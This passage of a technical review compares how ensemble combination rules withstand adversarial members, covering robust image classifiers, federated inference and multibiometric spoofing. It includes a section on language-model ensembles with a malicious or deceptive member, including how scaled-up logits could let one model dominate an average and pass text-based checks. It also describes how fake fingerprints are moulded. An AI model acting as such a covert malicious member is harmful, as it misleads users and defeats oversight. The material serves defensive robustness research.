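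Adding the logits of all three networks gave 51.9% accuracy, less than either of the two stronger networks alone. The sum and the mean of the logits always pick the same class. Devvrit and colleagues then tested each network on the images the attack had produced. TRADES classified 65.5% correctly, MART 66.8% and PGD 48.8%. They concluded that the PGD network's logits were driving the sum to the wrong class, and turned to majority voting.

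Three TRADES networks, which differed only in their random starting points, behaved differently.

| Robust accuracy | Three TRADES networks | PGD, MART and TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of logits, under AutoAttack | 56.4% | 51.9% |
| Majority vote, under AutoAttack aimed at the sum | 58.9% | 65.2% |
| Majority vote, under the strongest attack on it | 54.9% | 57.3% |

The sum did 1.5 points better than the vote for the three similar networks and 5.4 points worse for the mixed ones. This pattern matches the linear model's prediction and makes the results of Yu and colleagues compatible with those of Devvrit and colleagues. However, the attacks on the two rules differed, so the 1.5-point gap for the TRADES networks could be an artefact.

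The middle row also gives a rough measure of domination. On images aimed at the sum of the mixed networks, the sum was right 51.9% of the time and a vote was right 65.2% of the time. The sum was therefore wrong on about 13% of the test images where a vote among the same networks would have been right. The difference was only 2.5 points for the three TRADES networks, and the difference between CrossMax and the mean was 0.2 points for Jordan's ten networks.

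Devvrit and colleagues write that most of the attacked images fooled only one of the three networks, but the table suggests a smaller share. The sum failed on 48% of the images, and 13 points is a little over a quarter of that. In most of the remaining failures, at least two networks were probably wrong, sometimes on images they would have misclassified without an attack. However, the accuracies come from separate runs, and more networks may have been right when the sum first failed.

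They found further support for this when they attacked the two networks in each pair separately and compared the directions of the resulting changes. The average cosine similarity was 0.49 between two TRADES networks, 0.37 between TRADES and MART, and 0.20 between TRADES and PGD, so TRADES and MART were more likely to fail together than either was with PGD.

The advantage of voting was smaller when no member was weak. Devvrit and colleagues formed ensembles of three from five training methods whose robust accuracies were within 0.7 points of one another. The best ensemble that summed logits reached 57.9%, and the best that voted reached 59.2%. With a pool of seven methods, the best voting ensemble reached 59.8%, but one of its networks reached 57.6% on its own.

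### Attacking a vote fairly

Voting limits each member's influence, and the guarantee Maloyan proved relies on that limit. But voting also removes the gradient, so an evaluator has to attack a substitute for the vote, and a poor substitute makes the vote look stronger than it is.

Before 2020 the usual substitute was the sum of the logits. Devvrit and colleagues recount that *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) used this sum to break a voting ensemble whose members ran at different numerical precisions. The sum works badly when one member dominates it, because the attack can meet its objective by fooling that member alone while the majority stays correct. Devvrit and colleagues therefore developed three alternatives.

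At each step, their weakest-attacked method finds the networks that are still right, picks the one that gives the correct class the lowest probability, and changes the image to attack only that network. The second method adds up the networks' separate attack losses. The third applies this summed loss to every subset just large enough to form a majority, which for three networks means three pairs. The number of subsets grows quickly with the number of networks, so the third method is practical only for small ensembles.

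Against the mixed ensemble, AutoAttack aimed at the sum left the vote with 65.2% accuracy, while the weakest-attacked version left it with 57.3%. A tester who used only the first attack would have overstated robustness by about 8 points. Devvrit and colleagues also ran RayS, an attack that uses only the ensemble's final answers and no gradients. It left 62.6%, so there was no sign that the gradient-based attacks had missed an easy weakness.

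MORA found larger errors of this kind. Against an eight-member GAL ensemble that votes, AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 31.4%, and the full version of MORA reduced it to 20.2%. AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 30.9% when logits were averaged, so voting would have appeared slightly better to evaluators who used only AutoAttack.

MORA would probably not erase the 5.4-point advantage that Devvrit and colleagues found, although Yu and colleagues did not test those ensembles. The closest comparison is their adversarially trained DVERGE networks, where the vote's accuracy was less than 2 points lower under MORA than under AutoAttack.

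Transfer attacks avoid the gradient problem. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) used them against network intrusion detectors. The attacks succeeded 60% of the time against a majority vote, 55% against soft voting and 52% against a trained combiner. The ensembles were also less accurate under attack than some of their individual members. A rule-specific attack cannot explain the vote's poor result here, and the study attributes the ensembles' weakness to flaws that several members share.

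### Two defences from 2026

Designers of new defences still choose different rules for combining networks' outputs. *E-SMAD*, published by Naseem and colleagues in November 2026, averages the logits of three student networks that learn from one teacher network's softened probabilities. Each student gets a different pattern of softening for the wrong classes, so that the students learn different boundaries between those classes.

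Naseem and colleagues prefer averaging logits to averaging probabilities or voting because it preserves the relative size of each student's scores and lets the ensemble draw on what the different students have learned. They report no experiment in which the same students vote or average their probabilities, so their results do not show whether averaging logits works better. Preserving the relative size of the scores is also an advantage only when large logits go with correct answers.

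Naseem and colleagues used standard attacks with a perturbation limit of 0.1, about three times the usual. An ordinary attack can follow the gradient of averaged logits directly, without the differentiable substitute that a vote requires. They describe no attack that singles out one student, and they do not report how many students were right when the ensemble failed.

On CIFAR-10, the basic iterative method succeeded on 40.5% of images and projected gradient descent on 88.7%, with the same limit, step size and number of steps. As Pang and colleagues define the two attacks, they differ only in that projected gradient descent starts from a randomly altered image, so the large gap suggests that the gradient at the original image is misleading, a form of gradient masking. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which works directly on the logits, succeeded on every image.

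Sadig, Maleki and colleagues take the opposite view of outliers in *CEAR* (June 2026). Their defence trains five networks with different amounts of random noise and adds noise to the input again at test time. One version combines the networks' probabilities with a geometric median, so that a few corrupted predictions cannot dominate. Another averages the probabilities, giving more weight to networks that are more stable under noise.

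Sadig and colleagues attacked one network at a time, using three of the attacks in AutoAttack, and measured how often the altered images succeeded across the ensemble. On CIFAR-10 with a limit of 0.03, the success rate was 48.3% for the geometric median and 46.0% for the weighted average. The networks in the two versions were also exposed to noise differently during training, so the small gap is weak evidence of a difference between the rules.

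A rule that resists outliers should do well when only one network out of five is attacked. Attack success rates near one half therefore mean that the images often misled networks the attacker had not targeted. No attack was computed against the combined output, so the true robust accuracy could be much lower.

They also measured robustness in a way that does not depend on the attack. They classified many noisy copies of each image and used the results to certify, with high statistical confidence, that no change up to a given length could alter the answer. On CIFAR-10, with little noise and a length of 0.5, they certified correct answers for 51% of images with the geometric median, 47% with the weighted average and 44% with a majority vote. With more noise, varied training noise and a length of 1, the figures were 18%, 20% and 17%. The differences between the methods were modest, and their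 ranking changed with the setting.

It is not entirely clear which rule produced the figures for the geometric median. Sadig and colleagues give the standard definition, but when they discuss how much computation it requires, they describe averaging the logarithms of the probabilities, which would amount to the mean of logits.

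## Experiments that replace one member's output

When an experiment replaces one member's output, the others still process a clean input. This rules out the possibility that the attack fooled most members, so any extra error comes from the output the adversary supplies and how the rule combines it with the others.

### Four corrupted classifiers out of 17

In the main experiments of *Robust Federated Inference*, a central server combines the answers of 17 classifiers, each trained on its own data. The researchers split each training set unevenly among the classifiers, so one might see many cats and hardly any trucks. They trained small eight-layer ResNets from scratch for CIFAR-10. They fine-tuned a larger pretrained image network for CIFAR-100 and a pretrained language model for AG-News, a collection of news stories on four topics.

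Every member outputs probabilities, so these tests average probabilities rather than logits. Four members are adversaries, and the researchers gave them six attacks.

In logit flipping, each adversary reverses the sign of its own logits and doubles them, which favours the classes that originally had its lowest logits. The attack requires no knowledge of the other members.

In the Strongest Inverted Attack (SIA), an adversary assigns a probability of 1 to the most probable wrong class, which already has some support. In the separate version, each adversary picks that class from its own model's output. In the joint version, all four adversaries pick it from the ensemble's uncorrupted output, so they promote the same class.

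Two further attacks promote an implausible class. Loss maximisation picks the class with the lowest ensemble probability, and the class prior attack picks the class least similar to the ensemble's top class.

The gradient attack applies projected gradient descent to the reported probabilities instead of the pixels. The adversaries repeatedly adjust their four outputs to shrink the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring wrong class, while keeping each output a valid set of probabilities.

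The table gives the accuracy on CIFAR-10 for five of the attacks, in per cent.

| Rule | Logit flipping | SIA, separate | Loss maximisation | SIA, joint | Gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 65.4 | 59.8 | 58.7 | 42.7 | 24.6 |
| Per-class median | 56.7 | 53.3 | 53.8 | 49.3 | 27.8 |
| Geometric median | 63.9 | 59.1 | 63.3 | 45.3 | 25.4 |
| Trimmed mean | 63.3 | 59.4 | 62.5 | 44.8 | 27.2 |
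| DeepSet-TM | 67.6 | 62.6 | 61.0 | 51.4 | 48.2 |

DeepSet-TM is a trained rule that the researchers propose. The other four rules are fixed formulas, and all four did worst under the gradient attack. Against that attack, the three robust averages beat the mean by at most 3.2 points, while results varied by about 5 points between runs. On AG-News, the two medians did slightly worse than the mean.

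### Why the robust averages gain so little

Robust averages work best when the adversaries' reports are far from those of the honest members. Under loss maximisation, the honest members give the promoted class values near 0, so the adversaries' four reports of 1 are the highest for that class and the trimmed mean discards them all. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 66.6% with the mean and 74.9% with the trimmed mean.

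A report in favour of the runner-up does not stand out, because some honest members favour the runner-up too. Suppose that seven of the 13 honest members are certain of the correct class and six are certain of the same wrong class. The four adversaries also report certainty in that wrong class. For the correct class, the trimmed mean discards four 1s and four 0s and averages the remaining three 1s and six 0s, which gives 0.33. The wrong class gets 0.67. A rule that treats all members alike cannot distinguish the four false reports from the six honest mistakes, because the reports are identical.

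The mean's accuracy falls so far because the honest members were often unsure or divided. When probabilities are averaged, four adversaries among 17 members can change the winner only if the 13 honest members give the correct class an average lead of less than 4/13, or about 0.31, over some rival. An accuracy of 24.6% therefore implies that on about three quarters of the test images, the honest members on average either preferred a wrong class or gave the correct class a lead smaller than 0.31.

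Disagreement between the members strongly affects accuracy, as expected from the theorem on the trimmed mean. On CIFAR-10, the mean's worst-case accuracy was 13.6% with the most uneven split of the training data and 33.5% with the most even of the three splits, while the trimmed mean's was 16.4% and 36.2%. With the middle split, reducing the number of adversaries from four to three raised the mean's worst-case accuracy from 24.6% to 35.8%.

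The adversaries also did more damage when they coordinated. The joint SIA lowered the mean's accuracy by 17 points more than the separate version did, although in both versions every adversary gave some wrong class a probability of 1. In another test, the four adversaries each used a different attack, and the mean's accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 73.1%, compared with 56.0% under the joint SIA and 80.0% without any attack.

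The gap between 42.7% and 24.6% is larger than one would expect if both attacks ran as described. Against a mean of probabilities, the adversaries can do no better than assign probability 1 to the wrong class that the honest members jointly rate highest. The joint SIA differs only in how it chooses that class. It takes the runner-up from an output that still includes the adversaries' own uncorrupted answers, so it sometimes targets a different class. This difference alone would have to account for the whole gap.

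### The price of a median under mild attacks

Under logit flipping, the plain mean was more accurate than all three robust averages on all three datasets. The per-class median did worst, trailing the mean by 8.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 13 points on CIFAR-100.

Much of this loss occurs even without an attack. The mean then scored 80.0% on CIFAR-100 and the median 73.6%. With the most uneven training data, the figures were 77.9% and 65.0%. When few members have seen many examples of a class, the members that recognise it may be a minority. If eight of 17 members give the correct class a probability of 0.9 and the other nine give it nearly zero, the median is nearly zero but the mean is about 0.42. That is usually enough for the mean to pick the correct class if the nine are split among many classes.

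An operator who expects occasional faults or clumsy attacks might do better with the mean of probabilities. The median clearly helped against the joint SIA, gaining about 7 points on both image datasets.

### A rule trained to expect corrupted members

DeepSet-TM replaces the fixed formula with two small neural networks. The first processes each member's probabilities separately. A trimmed mean combines the results, and the second network turns the combined result into a score for each class. The order of the members doesn't affect the scores, because the first network processes every member in the same way.

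Because the order of the members doesn't matter, it is practical to train the rule on simulated attacks. With 17 members, there are 3,213 possible groups of one to four adversaries, compared with 61,489 if order mattered. At each training step, the researchers sampled 300 groups, used a gradient attack to find harmful outputs for them, and trained the networks to give the correct class anyway. The server needs labelled data for this, so the researchers set aside a tenth of the training set. On CIFAR-10, the simulated attacks lengthened training from about one minute to 86 minutes.

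DeepSet-TM had the highest worst-case accuracy on every dataset. However, its training used the same kind of gradient attack that was later the worst case for the other rules. When the researchers compared versions of their rule with and without this training, they left that attack out because including it would have been unfair. Leaving it out of the comparison with the fixed formulas as well changes the results considerably.

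| Worst-case accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | AG-News |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All six attacks** | | | |
| Mean | 24.6 | 39.3 | 54.9 |
| Per-class median | 27.8 | 41.7 | 53.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 27.2 | 44.9 | 55.3 |
| DeepSet-TM | 48.2 | 49.6 | 77.5 |
| **Without the gradient attack** | | | |
| Mean | 42.7 | 56.0 | 72.6 |
| Per-class median | 49.3 | 62.3 | 74.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 44.8 | 60.8 | 72.6 |
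| DeepSet-TM | 51.4 | 63.7 | 77.5 |

On CIFAR-10, DeepSet-TM's lead over the median shrinks from 20 points to 2, a gap within the variation between runs. The restriction favours the fixed formulas, since a real adversary could use gradients against them. Still, DeepSet-TM's advantage depends heavily on how well the gradient attack works against it.

The gradient attack may not work well. On AG-News, it left DeepSet-TM with 83.2% accuracy, while the class prior attack left it with 77.5%. The gradient attack could have produced the same outputs as the class prior attack, so its search must have missed more damaging outputs, which is a symptom of gradient masking. Raising the number of attack steps from 50 to 150 barely changed the result, but this does not rule out masking, because extra steps do not help when the gradients point the wrong way. The 48.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 shows no such symptom,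 because the gradient attack was the strongest of the six there.

### One adversary with amplified logits

*Robust Federated Inference* also reports tests with one adversary instead of four colluding members, in a comparison with an earlier defence that works on logits. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) designed that defence, *CoPur*, for systems in which several agents, such as sensors, each send a block of numbers to a central model. A compromised agent can send anything, but it corrupts only its own block. CoPur therefore looks for a plausible uncorrupted set of blocks that differs from the received set in only a few blocks, and passes this repaired set to a network that makes the decision.

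With no adversary, CoPur classified 73.0% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. With one adversary among 17 members, its accuracy fell to near the 10% expected from random guessing as the researchers raised the amplification in logit flipping from 1 to 16. DeepSet-TM, which receives probabilities, stayed stable.

A mean of logits shows why amplification can be so harmful. Suppose that all 17 members would produce the logits (6, 1, 0) for three classes, and one of them reverses its logits and multiplies them by $a$. The totals are

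$$(96-6a,\; 16-a,\; 0).$$

With $a=2$ the totals are 84, 14 and 0, so class 1 wins. With $a=16$ they are all zero, because the adversary exactly cancels the 16 honest members. With any larger $a$, class 3 wins, although every honest member ranks it last. If the server converts each member's logits to probabilities first, the adversary's output at $a=16$ is almost exactly (0, 0, 1). The averages are then 0.93 for class 1 and 0.06 for class 3, and increasing $a$ further does not change them.

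*Robust Federated Inference* attributes CoPur's collapse to its use of logits, and the arithmetic makes that plausible. But the comparison with DeepSet-TM does not isolate the cause. CoPur does not simply average logits, and DeepSet-TM not only takes bounded inputs but also uses a trimmed mean and is trained on simulated attacks.

The same comparison suggests that bounding the inputs is not enough on its own. A simpler relative of CoPur, which uses a neural network to map probabilities onto patterns typical of uncorrupted outputs, did even worse than CoPur. Converting logits to probabilities limits what one member can add to an average, but a trained network may react strongly to a small, unfamiliar change in its input.

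Under a version of SIA adapted to logits, CoPur lost a lot of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and AG-News but was fairly robust on CIFAR-100. In this attack, the adversary gives the runner-up class twice the largest logit and every other class the negative of that value. The researchers chose a factor of only two because larger factors harmed CoPur so much.

### Averaging language models token by token

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, converts the logits to probabilities and picks a token. Several models can write one text together if they share a vocabulary. At each step the system averages their outputs and picks one token, and all the models continue from the same text. The ensemble therefore makes a new classification for every token, with the vocabulary as the classes.

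In *Among Us*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when one model in a group is malicious. They started with five versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model, each fine-tuned on a different kind of data, and added a sixth model made to give wrong or harmful answers. They used ten benchmarks covering safety, reasoning, knowledge, programming and instruction-following to compare several ways of combining the models.

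When the logits were averaged, the mean score over the ten benchmarks rose from 0.487 with the five benign models to 0.500 after the malicious one joined. But the two routers, which send each query to one model to answer alone, lost up to 22% and up to 35% of their performance.

Like the max over members, a router uses one member's output and ignores the rest. When it picks the malicious model, no benign model can correct the answer.

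The gap between the routers and logit averaging is smaller when the attacks are matched. Yang and colleagues made their malicious models in four ways: with a hostile prompt, by altering the model's internal activations while it ran, by fine-tuning it on wrong answers, and by reinforcement learning with the reward reversed. The routers' largest losses came from altered activations, but Yang and colleagues tested logit averaging only with the fine-tuned and reinforcement-trained models. With those two kinds of model, the routers lost between 9% and 14% of their mean score.

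Logit averaging also scored poorly on some benchmarks even without an adversary, so those results show little about how much harm an adversary could do. On MMLU-redux, a multiple-choice knowledge test, the ensemble of five benign models scored 0.282, not far above guessing, while the original Qwen model alone scored 0.613. On DS-1000, a set of data-science programming problems, the ensemble scored 0.186 and Qwen alone scored 0.803.

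HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, is a better test. The reinforcement-trained model solved none of the problems alone, yet the ensemble's score rose from 0.829 to 0.850 when it was added. On CocoNot, which tests whether a model declines requests it should not fulfil, the same model scored 0.040 alone, and adding it lowered the ensemble's score from 0.499 to 0.454. This was the largest drop for logit averaging on any benchmark, but it was not statistically significant.

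### Wrong answers and extreme logits

Yang and colleagues attribute the result to each model's small weight in the average, which they say limits a malicious model's influence on the combined distribution. This holds only if the malicious model's logits stay within an ordinary range, because a model that can output logits of any size can make up for its small weight with larger logits.

The malicious models were each trained alone to give bad answers. The fine-tuned ones learned to imitate wrong or unsafe text, and the one trained with reinforcement learning learned to write answers that a reward model scored low. The training did not reward large logits or take the other five models into account.

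In one arithmetic question from the experiments, a girl bakes 30 cookies, another bakes twice as many, and they eat 10. The correct number left is 80, but a malicious model answered 70. Suppose the models have written everything up to the answer and must now choose its first digit, and each of the five benign models gives "8" a logit of 12 and "7" a logit of 7. The logits are invented. The table shows how likely the ensemble is to choose "7" if it picks between "7" and "8" at random in proportion to their combined probabilities.

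| Sixth model | Its logits for "8" and "7" | Mean logits | Chance of "7", averaging logits | Chance of "7", averaging probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 12 and 7 | 12.0 and 7.0 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Trained to answer wrongly | 7 and 13 | 11.2 and 8.0 | 4% | 17% |
| Built to exploit the average | 7 and 40 | 11.2 and 12.5 | 79% | 17% |

The model trained to answer wrongly gives "7" a logit 6 higher than "8", but the five benign models favour "8" by 25 logits in total. The system in the experiments would not have chosen "7", because it chose only from the most probable tokens that together hold 90% of the probability, and "8" alone holds more than that.

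The third model prefers "7" by 33 logits and wins, although its weight is still one sixth. Averaging probabilities makes this attack no more successful than the ordinary wrong answer, but it also raises that answer's chance from 4% to 17%. For a system that picks tokens at random, neither rule is safer in every case.

An ordinary malicious model can still decide a token when the benign models are unsure about it. If each of the five benign models preferred "8" to "7" by only 1 logit, a malicious model that preferred "7" by 6 logits would outweigh them. A long answer may contain many such tokens, and changing one of them could change the text that follows. The results of Yang and colleagues suggest that this did not happen often enough to lower the mean score, at least with the two malicious models they tried.

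An attacker who supplies a model can build the third kind with a simple change. A language model computes its logits by multiplying its final internal state by a matrix of weights. Multiplying that matrix by five turns a lead of 6 into a lead of 30. The model's own top token stays the same, so a test that always takes that token would not detect the change. Yang and colleagues did not test such a model, and they acknowledge that their settings may not capture more sophisticated or adaptive adversaries.

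Yang and colleagues' defences might not catch this attack either. A separate language model or a reward model scores each participant's first answer, and the system disables the worst participants. On average this recovered about 95% of the original performance for routers and for models that exchange text, but they did not test it with logit averaging. A model with inflated logits that answered well on most questions and badly on a few chosen ones would often pass a check based only on its text.

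The same experiments also tested a way of combining logits that is more exposed to single members. It takes the logits of the model that performed best on a development set and adds 0.2 times the difference between the best and worst models' logits (best minus worst). The best model therefore has a weight of 1.2, the worst −0.2, and the others zero. On GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, this method's score fell from 0.565 to 0.371 with the fine-tuned malicious model and to 0.220 with the reinforcement-trained one. The score for plain averaging rose slightly in both cases. This contrast is consistent with the explanation that small, equal weights protect against ordinary bad members, though it is not clear whether the malicious model was used as the best or the worst.

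### Which average the experiment used

The system may not have averaged logits. Yang and colleagues write that it did, but they took their methods from a shared software library. Feng, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *MoCo*, describe the library's method, "Logit Fusion", as averaging the models' next-token probabilities, while the package page describes it as merging logits. If the code averages probabilities, each of the six models could shift a token's probability by at most one sixth, and the result would be no evidence about unbounded logits.

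Yang and colleagues also give every model a weight of 1/3, although the system had five or six models. If the code adds logits with these weights, six models produce twice the average logit and five produce 5/3 of it. The top token is the same as with a true average, but the choice of token becomes less random when the sixth model is added. This could explain some of the slight rise in the mean score. If the code adds probabilities instead, the weights make no difference once the system rescales the result to sum to one.

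### Models that exchange text

Many systems of language models combine written answers instead of logits. Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025), in *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, studied a system of seven models in three layers. Three models answer the question, three more read those answers and write their own, and a final model reads the second set and writes the response.

Wolf and colleagues found that one deceptive model undid most of the benefit of combining models. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge compares each response to an open question with one from GPT-4, the win rate fell from 49.2% to 37.9%. On hard multiple-choice questions about long stories, accuracy fell from 92.8% to 44.3% when a model in the second layer argued for a wrong answer and against the right one. The final model alone scored 37.9%.

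The second drop was so large partly because the final model could not read the story and each of the others had only part of it. The final model had to judge their arguments by how convincing they were. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, all the models saw the question and either debated or gave each other feedback, and the worst average losses were 4.8% and 7.1%. Wolf and colleagues found that larger final models resisted deception better, but the improvement from 70 billion to 405 billion parameters was small.

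## Tests that spoof one fingerprint, face or sensor

If a system has separate sensors, an attacker can spoof just one of them. For example, an impostor can press a fake finger onto a fingerprint reader while the camera photographs the impostor's own face, so only the fingerprint member receives a fake input. This attack is more limited than output replacement because the attacker cannot choose the score that member produces. As with output replacement, a shared vulnerability cannot explain a failure, because only one member is attacked.

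### How fusion rules treat a fake finger

A system that checks identity by face and fingerprint has two matchers, programs that each compare a new reading with the one on file and compute a match score. When a user claims to be a certain person, a fusion rule combines the two scores, and the system accepts the claim if the result reaches a threshold. Because the system can only accept or reject the claim, each score corresponds to an ensemble member's margin between "genuine" and "impostor".

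The invented scores below compare a real user who gave poor readings with an impostor who has a good fake finger.

| Rule | Real user (fingerprint 0.5, face 0.6) | Impostor (fingerprint 0.9, face 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Product | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Minimum | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Maximum | 0.6 | 0.9 |

The sum gives the real user and the impostor the same score, and the maximum gives the impostor a higher one. The product and the minimum score the real user higher, because the impostor's low face score pulls the result down. The veto that harms a mean of logits helps the defence here, because the attacker wants to be accepted and a low score from the matcher that wasn't spoofed can prevent that. An attacker who wanted to lock out a real user could exploit the same veto.

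The likelihood ratio is a trained rule. It compares how common a pair of scores is among genuine users and among impostors:

$$\frac{p(s_1, s_2 \mid \text{genuine})}{p(s_1, s_2 \mid \text{impostor})}$$

Designers usually treat the two scores as independent, so the ratio is the product of one ratio for the fingerprint and one for the face. Suppose a fingerprint score is 10,000 times as common among genuine users as among impostors, while the face score is 50 times as common among impostors. The combined ratio is 200, so the system accepts the claim at any threshold up to 200, despite the poor face score. Because this rule multiplies the ratios, it is the biometric counterpart of averaging logits.

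When a system adds match scores or combines them in a likelihood ratio, one very high score can make up for a low one, so an impostor may not need to fake every trait. Many researchers believed that an impostor would have to, which would be right if each matcher had to accept the user separately. Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical Meta-Analysis of Presentation Attacks for Secure Multibiometric Systems*, trace the belief to intuition. Akhtar (2012), in *Security of Multimodal Biometric Systems against Spoof Attacks*, says it had no theoretical or experimental support and relied mainly on the fact that combined systems make fewer errors.

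### Simulated perfect fakes

Rodrigues, Ling and Govindaraju (2009), in *Robustness of multimodal biometric fusion methods against spoof attacks*, tested the belief with simulated fakes. They assumed that a fake trait has the same score distribution as the real one, and drew its scores from those of genuine users. In *Evaluation of biometric spoofing in a multimodal system* (Rodrigues, Kamat and Govindaraju, 2010), false acceptances by a face and fingerprint system rose "dramatically" when an impostor faked either trait.

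Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, measured this for the likelihood ratio, using scores from 517 people. At a threshold that accepted 90% of genuine users, the system accepted 0.1% of ordinary impostors. It accepted 10% of impostors who had a perfect fake of the face and about 70% of those who had a perfect fake of the fingerprint.

They conclude that the combined system is no more secure than either matcher alone, which seems slightly too harsh. At the same setting, a fingerprint matcher on its own would accept a perfect fake as often as the real finger, or 90% of the time. The face check therefore stopped some of these impostors, though far fewer than the old belief implied.

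Rodrigues and colleagues also proposed a remedy, an extended likelihood ratio that counts fakes among the impostors. In a version that Biggio and colleagues tested in 2016, half of all impostors use no fake, a quarter fake the fingerprint perfectly and a quarter fake the face perfectly. Let $r_1$ be the fingerprint's own likelihood ratio and $r_2$ the face's. The combined ratio becomes

$$\frac{1}{\dfrac{1}{2 r_1 r_2}+\dfrac{1}{4 r_2}+\dfrac{1}{4 r_1}} .$$

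This cannot exceed $4r_2$, however large $r_1$ is, so a fingerprint can no longer make up for a face that doesn't match. In the example above, the ratio falls from 200 to 0.08. A user whose fingerprint and face each have a ratio of 100 still gets about 198. The rule limits how much one member can contribute, much as softmax does when probabilities are averaged.

### Fakes made of latex, silicone and paper

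Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2012), in *Security evaluation of biometric authentication systems under real spoofing attacks*, tested combined systems with physical fakes. They confirmed that one fake trait can be enough to fool such a system, but also found that assuming a perfect fake can be too pessimistic.

Akhtar describes how to make fake fingerprints and faces. For a fingerprint, a person presses a finger into a plasticine-like material, and the experimenter fills the mould with silicone, latex, gelatin or alginate. For faces, the experimenters used printed photographs or held up a laptop showing a photograph of the user. One set of fake faces used personal photos that users had volunteered, to imitate an attacker who searches social networks.

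One fusion rule was a weighted sum, with weights chosen to best separate genuine users from impostors. With a threshold meant to admit 1% of ordinary impostors, the system admitted 0.73% in the test. A latex fingerprint raised the rate to 64.91%, while a photograph on a laptop screen raised it only to 2.17%.

The difference does not mean that the photograph was the worse fake. Biggio and colleagues' 2016 study makes it possible to check, because it measures how close fakes come to the real thing. It models the score of a fake as

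$$S_{\text{fake}} = \alpha\, S_{\text{genuine}} + (1-\alpha)\, S_{\text{impostor}},$$

where $\alpha$ varies from one attempt to the next. If $\alpha$ is always 1, the fake is perfect, and if it is always 0, the fake is useless. The table gives the average of $\alpha$ for each kind of fake.

| Fake | Average $\alpha$ |
|---|---|
| Fingerprint, alginate or an early set in silicone | 0.08 |
| Fingerprint, gelatin | 0.23 |
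| Fingerprint, latex or a later set in silicone | 0.40 |
| Face, volunteered personal photo or 3D mask | 0.38 |
| Face, printed photo | 0.78 |
| Face, photo on a laptop screen | 0.91 |

The perfect-fake assumption was thus nearly right for photographs on a screen, which the experimenters had taken under conditions like those of the check, but it was far from right for every fake fingerprint. Yet the latex finger, at 0.40, got past the weighted sum about 65% of the time, while the nearly perfect photograph hardly ever did. How much the decision depended on each matcher probably mattered most in that system, and a mediocre fake of the influential trait was enough.

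The average also depended much more on how the fake was made than on the sensor or the matching software, so Biggio and colleagues could simulate a known type of fake on a system where nobody had tried it.

### False acceptances by fusion rule

For their main test, Biggio and colleagues used two collections of fakes that they had not used to build the model. The fingerprints came from 500 fingers, with fakes made of materials such as Playdoh, gelatin and silicone. The faces came from 50 people, with fakes made from warped photographs, photographs with the eyes cut out, and videos. Both sets of fakes had an average $\alpha$ of about a third.

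The table gives the percentage of impostors accepted at a threshold that rejects 2% of genuine users. In each attack, the impostor fakes one trait and uses their own for the other.

| Rule | No fake | Fake fingerprint | Fake face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.0 | 23.2 | 15.3 |
| Weighted sum | 0.0 | 25.8 | 13.2 |
| Product | 0.0 | 23.4 | 4.9 |
| Minimum | 3.8 | 53.5 | 9.3 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.0 | 37.8 | 3.1 |
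| Extended likelihood ratio | 0.4 | 49.8 | 4.0 |

The best of the six rules still accepted nearly a quarter of the fake fingers, although the impostor's own face was in front of the camera. Standard deviations across the 25 runs were 14 to 28 points in the fingerprint column, so small differences between rules mean little.

The minimum rule comes closest to requiring both traits, yet it did worst against fake fingers. Biggio and colleagues explain that a genuine user passes only if both scores are high enough, and real users sometimes give one poor reading. To reject no more than 2% of genuine users, the designer has to lower the threshold, which also lets in impostors whose faces are not a good match.

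The same trade-off may explain why the extended likelihood ratio accepted more fake fingers than the ordinary version did. It also requires some support from both traits, and it is designed for perfect fakes, which did not occur in this test.

Most of the rules accepted fake fingers much more often than fake faces. Biggio and colleagues attribute this to the accuracy of the fingerprint matcher. When a rule has learned to rely on the more accurate member, an attacker has more reason to target that member. The likelihood ratio accepted 37.8% of fake fingers and 3.1% of fake faces, while the plain sum, which weights the two matchers equally, had the smallest gap.

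Biggio and colleagues also trained a support vector machine, a classifier that can learn curved boundaries between groups, on simulated fakes of realistic quality. Adding these fakes to the training reduced the share of fake fingers it accepted from 42.0% to 17.9% but raised the share of fake faces it accepted from 5.5% to 19.1%. The plain product had the lowest average error rate of the ten rules they tried, 7.1%, with ordinary impostors counted as half the average and each kind of fake as a quarter. They caution that an untrained rule like the product does well only when the scores suit it.

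The comparison omits the maximum, so it cannot confirm that the maximum is weaker than the sum. The researchers used physical fakes, but they paired faces and fingerprints from different people at random, and the owners of the fingers had helped to make the moulds. A thief working from a print left on a glass might well produce a poorer copy. These are also laboratory results with matchers from 2015 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about any system now in use.

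### A median of five readings

With two scores, the median equals the mean. In *Robust multimodal face and fingerprint fusion in the presence of spoofing attacks*, Wild, Radu and colleagues (2016) used five readings (four fingerprints and a face) for each of 85 composite people. They replaced between none and all of an impostor's readings with fakes of the target's.

They measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the system accepts impostors as often as it rejects genuine users. The table gives it in per cent.

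| Rule | No fakes | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0 | 2.32 | 5.71 | 7.52 | 10.38 | 12.24 |
| Product | 0 | 3.35 | 7.61 | 9.48 | 12.64 | 15.72 |
| Median | 0.42 | 0.87 | 1.20 | 3.91 | 6.74 | 10.03 |
| Median filter, narrow | 0 | 1.03 | 2.04 | 3.50 | 6.23 | 9.53 |
| 1-median filter with fake detection | 0.47 | 0.81 | 1.16 | 1.39 | 1.71 | 1.81 |

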